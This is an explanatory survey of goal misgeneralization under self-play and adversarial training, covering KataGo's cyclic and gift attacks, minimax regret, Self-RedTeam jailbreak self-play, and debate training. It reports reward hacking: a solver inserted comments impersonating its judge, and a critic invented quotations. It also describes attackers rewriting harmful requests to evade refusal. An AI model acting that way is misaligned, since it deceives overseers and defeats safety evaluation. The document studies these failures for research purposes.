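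The searches used in practice can miss the worst change to an input. Suppose an input has two features with values 1 and 0.1, and a classifier labels it correctly if its score is positive. Classifier A uses the first feature as its score, which gives 1. Classifier B adds five times the second feature, which gives 1.5. If the adversary may change each feature by up to 0.3, A's score can fall to 0.7, which is still correct, but B's can fall to 1.5 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is wrong. A search that only tries changes of 0.2 lowers B's score only to 0.3, so it never finds the error. Training against this search may then favour B, even though A has the lower worst-case loss.

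We can describe this outcome in the usual vocabulary by calling the worst-case loss the base objective. The search estimates that loss imperfectly, and B does well on the estimate but not on the loss itself. Worst-case loss is fixed, training lowers it to the extent that the search is good, and a single classifier can do badly on it. But a high loss shows only that a classifier fails by this standard, not that it pursues some other goal, which goal misgeneralization also requires.

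The way developers combine the tests affects how informative the standard is. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* studies problems in which a design either passes or fails each test. If only the single worst result counts, a classifier that fails one test in a million gets the same score as one that fails them all. Averaging over examples, as the formula for L(θ) does, avoids this. Developers must also decide how large a change to allow, and this limit can determine whether a classifier passes. In the example above, B classifies the input correctly under every change of up to 0.2 but fails at 0.3.

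## What counts as goal misgeneralization when the training environment is other players?

A player's exploitability shows how badly it can lose, but not whether it has learned the wrong goal. To identify goal misgeneralization, we have to compare training situations, where the learned and intended goals led to the same behaviour, with new situations, where they do not. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the coin-collecting game, defines goal misgeneralization using a true reward R, a set E of training environments and a set E′ of test environments. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if, for some other reward R′, it acts like an R′-maximizer in both sets but like an R-maximizer only in E.

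In the coin experiments, researchers chose both E, the levels with the coin at the far right, and E′, the levels with the coin anywhere. In self-play, the opponent is part of the learner's environment, so E is a set of opponents. The players generate this set as they learn, rather than researchers choosing it in advance, and it changes at every update. It contains only the learner's present and past versions, so any other opponent is new, whether a beginner or a champion.

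A change of partner can reveal a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles, while its total reward became more and more negative, even though it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. Both cases are easy to classify because the training partner followed a fixed script, so "follow the partner" was a good proxy for "visit the spheres in the right order" throughout training.

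In self-play, opponents' behavior isn't fixed in advance. If every new opponent counts as a distribution shift, then requiring a shift for goal misgeneralization excludes almost nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the narrower concept of a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, which is roughly a shift to situations where pursuing a proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior. To recognize such a shift in a game, we first have to decide which opponents made up the training distribution.

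### Three candidates for the training distribution

Take the self-play learner that goes from rock to paper to scissors, and suppose that developers stop training it at scissors. The finished player meets someone who always plays rock, and it loses every game. How we classify these losses depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Opponents in it | Is the rock player new? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
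| Final opponents | Paper | Yes | The player failed to generalize |
| All opponents met in training | Rock and paper | No | The player forgot how to beat rock |
| All possible opponents | Every strategy | No | Training did not reach the objective |

The first baseline fits gradient descent, since the most recent games have the most direct influence on the latest parameters. But under this baseline, the rock player counts as new even though the learner could beat rock one step earlier. Programs of this kind usually learn from a window of recent games, so how far back "final" reaches also depends on the window length developers choose.

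With the second baseline, a habit that formed early in training and survived still counts as a product of the training distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses the same approach for its tree-chopping agent, counting everything the agent has experienced so far as training data. But this baseline ignores order. A learner that met rock and then paper has the same baseline as one that met paper and then rock, although the two may end up playing differently. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, even outside self-play, researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes what an agent does in new situations. It tested agents from over 100 different training pipelines in more than 250 new environments each, to see whether the pipeline predicts the behaviour.

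If the baseline includes every possible opponent, no opponent is outside it, so poor play never counts as misgeneralization. This choice removes the concept instead of clarifying it. Researchers also cannot test a player against every opponent. They can train an opponent to look for weaknesses, or search for them directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a direct search method, MADRID, which looks for game settings where an agent makes mistakes and needs no further training.

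The second baseline seems the best of the three for goal misgeneralization, if we also require that the finished player still do well against the opponents it met in training. The scissors player does not, so its losses to rock are due to forgetting. A player that beats all its past opponents and then loses to a new one is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. The Go program KataGo is a well-documented example.

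### How weak players beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board that usually has 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learns through self-play in the same way as AlphaZero. Go programmers measure search in *visits* per move, and more visits generally make a program stronger.

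*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. Each adversary started with random parameters, played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both sides. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo and then stronger ones.

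The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left some stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary also passed, and the game ended. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, so the adversary won. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that these games were very different from those in self-play. They stopped this adversary completely with a hand-written rule against early passing.

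They then repeated the attack against KataGo with the new rule and got a second adversary, which uses what they call a cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary surrounds and captures the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

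The adversary is nevertheless a weak player. It beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, which completes a cycle. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. That may still be true among strong players, because two of the players in this cycle are weak. But the cycle shows that a program can rank near the top among strong players and still have a serious weakness that the ranking does not reveal.

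People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

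On the first two baselines, the adversary is outside KataGo's training distribution, but the positions it creates may not be entirely new. In a discussion of the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so self-play may have included a few such positions among millions of games. Whether these losses count as "out of distribution" depends on whether the distribution is over opponents or positions, and on how rare a position must be to count as absent.

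### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. No practical program can withstand every possible opponent, so they required only that a robust program avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and that training an adversary to beat it take a lot of computing power.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a defended network, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence had. They also found the "gift attack", in which KataGo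 needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. KataGo would normally recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevents it, and it loses far more than two stones.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, but the next adversary usually learned to beat it, at least when KataGo searched little.

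For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. They instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. They estimate that the program reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

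Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences, although more search helped against some of them:

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with hand-written positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with hand-written positions | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with hand-written positions | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
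| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search also helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate against it fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

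The nine-round experiment meets the condition for a good test case, because the final KataGo still beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, including the original. But it is hard to say how new the next adversary was. All the adversaries captured a ring, differing in details such as its size, its position and the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. The new adversary belongs with the training opponents if we describe them as "players that try to capture a ring", but not if we describe them by the exact patterns they create. KataGo's losses to the new adversary suggest that it learned something closer to the exact patterns.

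In CoinRun, adding a few training levels with randomly placed coins helped a lot, but the test levels did not change in response to the agent. An adversary trains against the finished player, so it finds the situations in which that player is weak. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust.

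### Is self-play itself the cause?

The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. They suggest that a player whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning gains little from exploring unusual positions. Both copies can settle into a way of judging groups that works well when they play each other but fails against an outsider.

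Wu gives a similar explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Self-play explores ordinary fights between groups quite well, but it produces few large rings, and fights involving rings vary enormously. Practice with one kind seems to help too little with the others. On this account, self-play fails to supply the right data, and the network also fails to generalize from the data it gets. The failure to generalize matters because the nine-round defence supplied many games with rings and still did not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues leave open that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally.

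One way to test their suggestion would be to train a strong Go program by a different method. They mention policy-space response oracles, which train new players against a mixture of earlier ones, much as the double oracle algorithm does, and DeepNash, which aims for an equilibrium and has learned to play the board game Stratego. If programs trained in these ways resisted cyclic attacks without special positions added to their training, that would be good evidence that ordinary self-play contributes to the vulnerability.

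KataGo's public training run began in 2020 and was still active in late 2026, with over 106 million training games. In August 2026 the project began switching its self-play from convolutional networks to transformers, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. There is no mention of cyclic attacks in the project's log of updates. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so they do not measure whether an adversary could still beat the new one. The earlier transformer's losses make it doubtful that the switch alone will remove the weakness, although that program had less than 4% as much training as the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked.

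KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. When it played Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, in 2026, Shin received two extra stones and more time because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. With that help, Shin won 2–1. The cyclic attack, by contrast, had worked even when KataGo had a nine-stone advantage.

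### The case for a failure of capability

The obvious reading is that KataGo is trying to win and makes a mistake. The game reward never changed, and the same rules determine the winner against an adversary as against a copy. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning also collapses once it detects that it will lose the ring, so there is no sign that it counts losing the ring as a success.

Wu has proposed that the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. To judge whether a group is safe, a player needs to know how many liberties, or adjacent empty points, it has. The correct method is to collect all these points and count each one once. A simpler method is to pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties beside it. This works well for groups whose branches come to an end, but in a ring the total can travel round more than once, so a ring with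 four liberties might seem to have eight or twelve. Large rings are so rare that training puts little pressure on the network to learn the more complicated method.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this idea, combined with the way convolutional networks pass information, was the main explanation. The best evidence for it is that the misjudgement usually disappears if one edits the board to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues found related evidence inside the network. A few channels of one layer differed strongly between two positions that were one stone apart, one with a ring and one without. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The transformer's losses count against the convolutional part of Wu's explanation, but they do not affect the argument about rare data.

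The liberty-counting rule resembles the proxy in CoinRun because it is easier to learn than the correct rule and agrees with it on nearly all the training data. But the CoinRun proxy, "go right", is a rule about where to move, while a liberty count describes the state of the board. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities in reinforcement learning roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. By that distinction, miscounting liberties is a capability failure.

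The gift attack fits this reading even better. When Wu changed the rule about repeated positions, the network's predictions for the relevant positions did not change, even though the rule decided who would win. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralized from similar shapes, which are usually harmless in ordinary games.

### The case for a wrong goal

The alternative reading starts from what training rewarded. KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, learned from self-play games to estimate the probability of winning from a given position *if the opponent plays like KataGo*. Let W(s) be this probability for a position s. A player that chooses moves to maximize W will do very well in self-play, where W is its chance of winning. Against an adversary, W can differ from the chance of winning. If a copy of KataGo would overlook the threat to a ring, W can be close to 1 in a position that is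 already lost against best play.

We could describe KataGo as competently pursuing the goal "reach positions from which I would beat a player like myself". An agent with that goal would build the same rings, leave them undefended and lose in the same way. This fits the definition in *CoinRun*, with W as the basis of R′. KataGo would act like an R′-maximizer against both copies and adversaries, but this would be the way to win only against copies.

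The capability requirement in *Goal Misgeneralization* complicates this. The paper provisionally counts a system as capable of a task if developers could tune it to do the task quickly, compared with training it from scratch. By this test, KataGo is arguably capable of defending against Wang and colleagues' original adversary, since including a small share of special positions in its training was enough to stop that adversary, but it is not capable of defending against every player that uses cyclic attacks, because nine rounds of training were not enough. The same loss can therefore count as goal misgeneralization or as a failure of capability, depending on how broadly we describe the opponent.

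A strong objection to the whole reading is that a player with the goal "beat players like myself" behaves just like one that wants to win and wrongly assumes that its opponent thinks as it does. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, the opponent's behaviour is part of how the environment works, so a false assumption about it would be a failure of capability. In a maze, the walls belong to the environment and the cheese to the reward, and we can usually tell mistakes about the two apart. In self-play, a player's current objective combines the game reward with the opponent's behaviour, so such mistakes are harder to tell apart.

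If we take this current objective as what KataGo was trained on, we can also argue that its goal did not misgeneralize, because training rewarded it for beating copies of itself and it does beat them. Its losses to the adversary would then be an outer alignment failure, because the developers wanted a program that plays well against anyone but trained it on a narrower objective.

### An observation that would separate the two readings

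The readings imply different behavior when a player knows its ring is in danger and faces a threat that a copy of itself would overlook. A player that wants to win will defend the ring, while one that only aims to beat copies of itself has no reason to and will play elsewhere. Correcting KataGo's judgement of the ring, and changing nothing else, would therefore distinguish the readings. This follows the reasoning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a better model of the world does not correct a wrong goal.

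Wang and colleagues tried giving KataGo more search, which comes close to such a correction. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, their Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it ranked a winning move first in eight. This supports the capability reading, since KataGo defends itself when its search finds the danger. In five harder positions, from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, even a billion visits did not lead it to a winning move. That does not favour either reading, because the search may not have found the danger.

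However, the search results are not decisive, because programmers wrote KataGo's search procedure, and it scores finished games by the real rules. With enough visits, it also explores replies that a copy of KataGo would rarely make. So even a network that had learned only to beat copies of itself would find more winning moves with enough search. A better test would examine the network alone. For example, researchers could alter the channels that Wang and colleagues identified so that the network evaluates the ring correctly, then check whether it gives a higher probability to the move that saves the ring.

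A simpler test would replay the decisive positions with a copy of KataGo in the adversary's place. If KataGo's move also loses to the copy, it was a mistake even for a player whose only goal is to beat copies of itself, and the wrong-goal reading fails for that position. If the move wins, both readings remain possible, because the copy may have the same blind spot.

Wu's account of the first defence gives some indirect evidence on this point. Some self-play games began from positions with rings, and within two months the network's predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically. KataGo was still playing only against itself, so the results of these games must often have contradicted its earlier predictions. Those predictions were therefore probably wrong even for games against players like itself, although the copies were also improving during those months. Together with the search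 results, this makes a failure of capability the better-supported explanation of the cyclic attack.

Such a verdict is easier to reach in Go, because both players see the whole board. The position determines whether a ring can survive best play, so a player can be wrong about it whoever its opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that loses to rock by playing scissors has not misjudged the game, because whether scissors is a good move depends on the opponent. To find out whether the player's goal is to win or only to beat paper, we would have to tell it what its opponent is going to play and see whether it switches, which is possible only if the player can receive that information.

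## Does an adversary built into training give the learner a fixed objective?

After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo still lost to the next adversary. The result might have been different if the adversary used in training had found every weakness. Researchers have worked out what such an adversary would achieve in a simpler case, where it chooses the situations a single agent trains in.

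### Regret

An agent that searches mazes for cheese meets many different layouts, or *levels*. Let V(π, m) be the expected return of policy π in level m. The policy's *regret* in that level is the gap between this and the best possible return there:

G(π, m) = max_π′ V(π′, m) − V(π, m)

If the best policy would earn 0.9 and the agent earns 0.2, its regret is 0.7. In ordinary training, levels come from a fixed distribution and the agent maximizes its average return. Under *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the distribution on which the agent's average regret is highest, and the agent tries to make that regret as low as possible. The adversary can do no better than to choose the agent's worst level every time, so each policy's score is

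max_m G(π, m)

Like exploitability and worst-case loss, this number depends only on the policy, so its negative could serve as the base objective in the equation for θ*.

Suppose the adversary minimizes the agent's return, and in some levels walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in those levels, so all policies tie for worst-case return, and the agent learns nothing if the adversary keeps choosing them. An adversary that maximizes regret avoids this problem, because regret is 0 wherever no policy could do better than the agent.

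### What a perfect adversary guarantees

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove two theorems about these objectives in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal there and still fall short of the best true return by more than some amount C, where returns range from 0 to 1. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

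The first theorem concerns ordinary training. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly everywhere and fall short by more than βC after deployment. This is because such a policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If all levels after deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.8, it then loses more than 0.8. The theorem shows that such a policy would count as nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

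According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any distribution of levels. The minimum is 0 because a policy that can see which level it is in could play all of them perfectly. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and also on average over any distribution of levels.

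Maximizing average return and minimizing worst-case regret would be equivalent under perfect optimization, as long as every level had some chance of appearing in training. Real training always stops short of perfection, so in practice it matters that the two objectives treat imperfect policies differently. A policy that fails completely in one level out of a hundred loses only 0.01 in average return but has a worst-case regret of up to 1.

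The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the kinds of levels that the agent will meet later. The reward must be correct even in unusual levels, where developers are most likely to have specified it badly. If the agent cannot see which level it is in, the bound must include the regret that no policy could avoid. The adversary must also find the worst levels, at least approximately. If it always comes within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η.

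Finally, training has to reach a policy with low worst-case regret. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that earlier methods of this kind had guarantees only if training converged. Their algorithm provably converges in the zero-sum case. It relies on an objective that is strongly concave on the adversary's side, which gives the adversary a single best response to each policy. General min-max problems lack this property. The method outperformed earlier ones in two of three test environments.

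### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
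| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time collecting keys it couldn't use.

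The experimenters compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. The first, *prioritized level replay*, draws levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels in its buffer, to explore variations on those the agent finds hard. Each adversary used one of two measures of regret. The exact measure used a program that solved each maze to find the best possible return. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level instead.

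In most cases, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels far more often than the training distribution supplied them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the share was zero, this version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to select, because its edits never turned an ordinary level into one. A variant whose edits could do this prevented goal misgeneralization even when the share was zero.

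With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely get a high return by chance in levels with few chests. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0 even though it could have opened two more, so the adversary has no reason to choose that level.

The estimate also changes during training. If a later version of the agent opens all three chests, the estimated regret of the earlier policy rises, although that policy is the same. So the true regret of a policy is fixed, but this adversary selects levels using an estimate that depends on the history of training.

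Minimax regret thus gives the learner a fixed standard even though its training levels keep changing. Whether training selects for low worst-case regret depends on how good the adversary is. If the adversary is poor, the key collector is still misaligned by that standard, but training may never have favoured a better policy over it.

### When the adversary is a partner

An adversary that chooses mazes cannot make the agent's regret high by choosing an impossible one, but an adversary that plays alongside the agent has more ways to cause trouble. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers apply adversarial training from zero-sum games to cooperative ones. A small game much like the paper's example shows the problem. The learner chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and both receive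 the number in the cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimize the learner's reward will always play E. This is *self-sabotage*, because it also lowers the partner's own reward in the game. The learner's worst-case reward is then a fixed function of its policy, but the learner can't learn anything from it because every policy gets −1.

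Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the adversary to use only *rational* policies, meaning best responses to at least one possible partner. C is the best response to A, and D to B, but E is never a best response. Against rational partners, a learner that always plays A or always plays B has a worst-case reward of 0, while one that plays each half the time gets 0.5. The restriction changes nothing in zero-sum games, where an adversary that minimizes the learner's reward is already maximizing its own.

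To enforce the restriction, they add a third player, the *manipulator*. The adversary trains only to maximize its own ordinary reward, with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator learns to play so that whatever the adversary learns from it works badly with the real learner. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

They tried this in a game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. Ordinary adversarial training produced learners that earned 0 because the adversary collected no coins. With the restriction, the learner earned 0.65 in training, and 0.72 and 0.88 against two kinds of rational attacker. An agent trained by self-play earned 0.98 with its usual partner but only 0.16 against one of these attackers.

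Using regret does not solve the problem by itself. The PAIRED method estimates regret by comparing the learner with a second agent in the same environment. When a partner plays the role of the environment, it can cooperate with the second agent and sabotage the learner, which makes the learner's regret look high. In the coin game, PAIRED's learner earned 0.13 in training, compared with 0.93 when the partner had to be rational.

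Rational adversaries also found weaknesses that would matter with well-meaning partners. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, a self-play agent scored 240 with its usual partner, but the restricted method found a partner with which it scored 4.6. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise around each other, and this partner moved counterclockwise. Either convention works if both cooks follow it. The agent had adapted to the only partners it trained with, so it would be odd to say that it had learned the wrong goal.

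### Attack and defence in one language model

In most games, written rules determine who won. A conversation has no such rules, so developers who train language models against each other need something else to score the result, often another model. The scoring model can stay fixed while the players learn.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to train models to refuse harmful requests. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder to judge, and the defender answers. A separate classifier labels the request and the answer as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the defender refused. The attacker wins points if the defender gives a harmful answer, complies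 with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and the defender loses the same number. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from doing well by refusing everything. There are also smaller rewards for using the required format and for keeping the original intent of the request.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the underlying zero-sum game, the defender answers every prompt safely. In their game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, an attacker could use that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender could then do better by always refusing, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

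The theorem describes an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues make clear that it does not guarantee training will reach one. "Safe" here means only safe according to the classifier. The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas a language model picks its answers partly at random. For a defender that does this, the same reasoning shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. That does not rule out a defender that answers some prompt unsafely 10% of the time and scores 0.2 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.08.

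The theorem differs from the actual training in another way. Its proof depends on a defender that always refuses. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as constraints on the players, and one of these constraints rules out that defender by forbidding refusals of harmless requests. The proof can be repaired if the defender can refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones safely.

Self-RedTeam made all five models tested safer. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training and 37% afterwards. Training the same model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, lowered the rate to about 50%. After Self-RedTeam training, the model still complied with 97% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99%. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86%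 of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

These results also show how much the current objective can differ from the fixed standard. In the training runs that Liu and colleagues plot, the defender eventually avoided harmful answers to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time. But on the benchmark just mentioned, the five trained models still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of requests. The defender's worst score over all possible prompts would be a suitable base objective, since it depends only on the defender and the frozen classifier. By that standard, training stopped well short, because the attacker no longer found the prompts on which the defender failed.

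Since one network plays both sides, its two game rewards add up to zero whatever it does, so their sum cannot serve as a base objective. The learning algorithm instead adjusts the attacker's outputs according to the attacker's reward and the defender's outputs according to the defender's. We can ask whether the network is aligned as a defender, but the game provides no single objective for the network as a whole.

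### Debates and verifiers

A frozen judge gives the players a fixed game reward, but they may learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a Google Gemini language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. If the solver received r, the critic received 1 − r. The experimenters knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

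Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline scored 72.6%, and a model trained directly on correct answers scored 77.3%. In preliminary experiments with a frozen critic, the solver did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the solver changes.

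The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it soon won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they expect critics to learn to exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. This is an outer alignment failure, because the critic is pursuing what its training rewards. The solver still became more accurate in this experiment, and letting it reply to the critic helped further.

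Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles. The win rate in self-play can stay steady while both players change at the same pace, so they matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first and had apparently stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear cycling. This test alone could miss a long cycle, because a player in one could also keep beating its recent predecessors, as paper beats rock. The stable accuracy on new problems is better evidence against a cycle, since it does not depend on the opponent.

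In a *prover–verifier game*, the judge, called the verifier, learns too. One prover tries to write correct answers that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover tries to get incorrect ones accepted. The verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers need to know the correct answers during training, and these stay fixed while the examples change. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) works out the equilibrium of a related game, in which one player searches for evidence and the other decides whether to accept it. Without a sneaky player, the searcher always supplies the easiest evidence and the threshold for accepting it drops to zero.

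*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a training schedule that partly restores a fixed objective. The verifier and its opponents take turns learning, and each model restarts from its original parameters each round. The final verifier therefore learns only from the last round's examples. Its base objective is to classify those examples correctly, so the usual definition of inner alignment applies. Earlier rounds affect which examples it sees, but its objective stays fixed while it learns.

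### Models that set their own tasks

In other systems, one model sets tasks for another, and the tasks are meant to be useful rather than as hard as possible. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to invent programming problems and to solve them, without any human-written problems. The model proposes a short program and an input. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails or gives different outputs on two runs, and otherwise records the correct output. As a solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

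The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward is 0 if the current solver always succeeds or always fails at the task, and otherwise 1 − q, where q is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. Python's check of a given answer always returns the same result, but the proposer's reward for a given task changes as the solver improves.

Zhao and colleagues do write down an objective for the whole system, namely the expected value of

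r_propose + λ · r_solve

where λ sets the balance between the two roles. This could pass for a fixed base objective, because one network plays both roles and its parameters largely determine the result. But take λ = 1 and ignore penalties for bad formatting. A task that the solver gets right with probability q earns the proposer 1 − q and the solver q on average, which adds up to 1 for every q between 0 and 1. A weak model that sets itself easy sums and a strong model that sets itself hard programs get the same total. With another value of λ, the total depends on how often the model solves its own tasks, but still not on how hard the tasks are. The formula stays fixed and yet does not measure what the developers want to improve.

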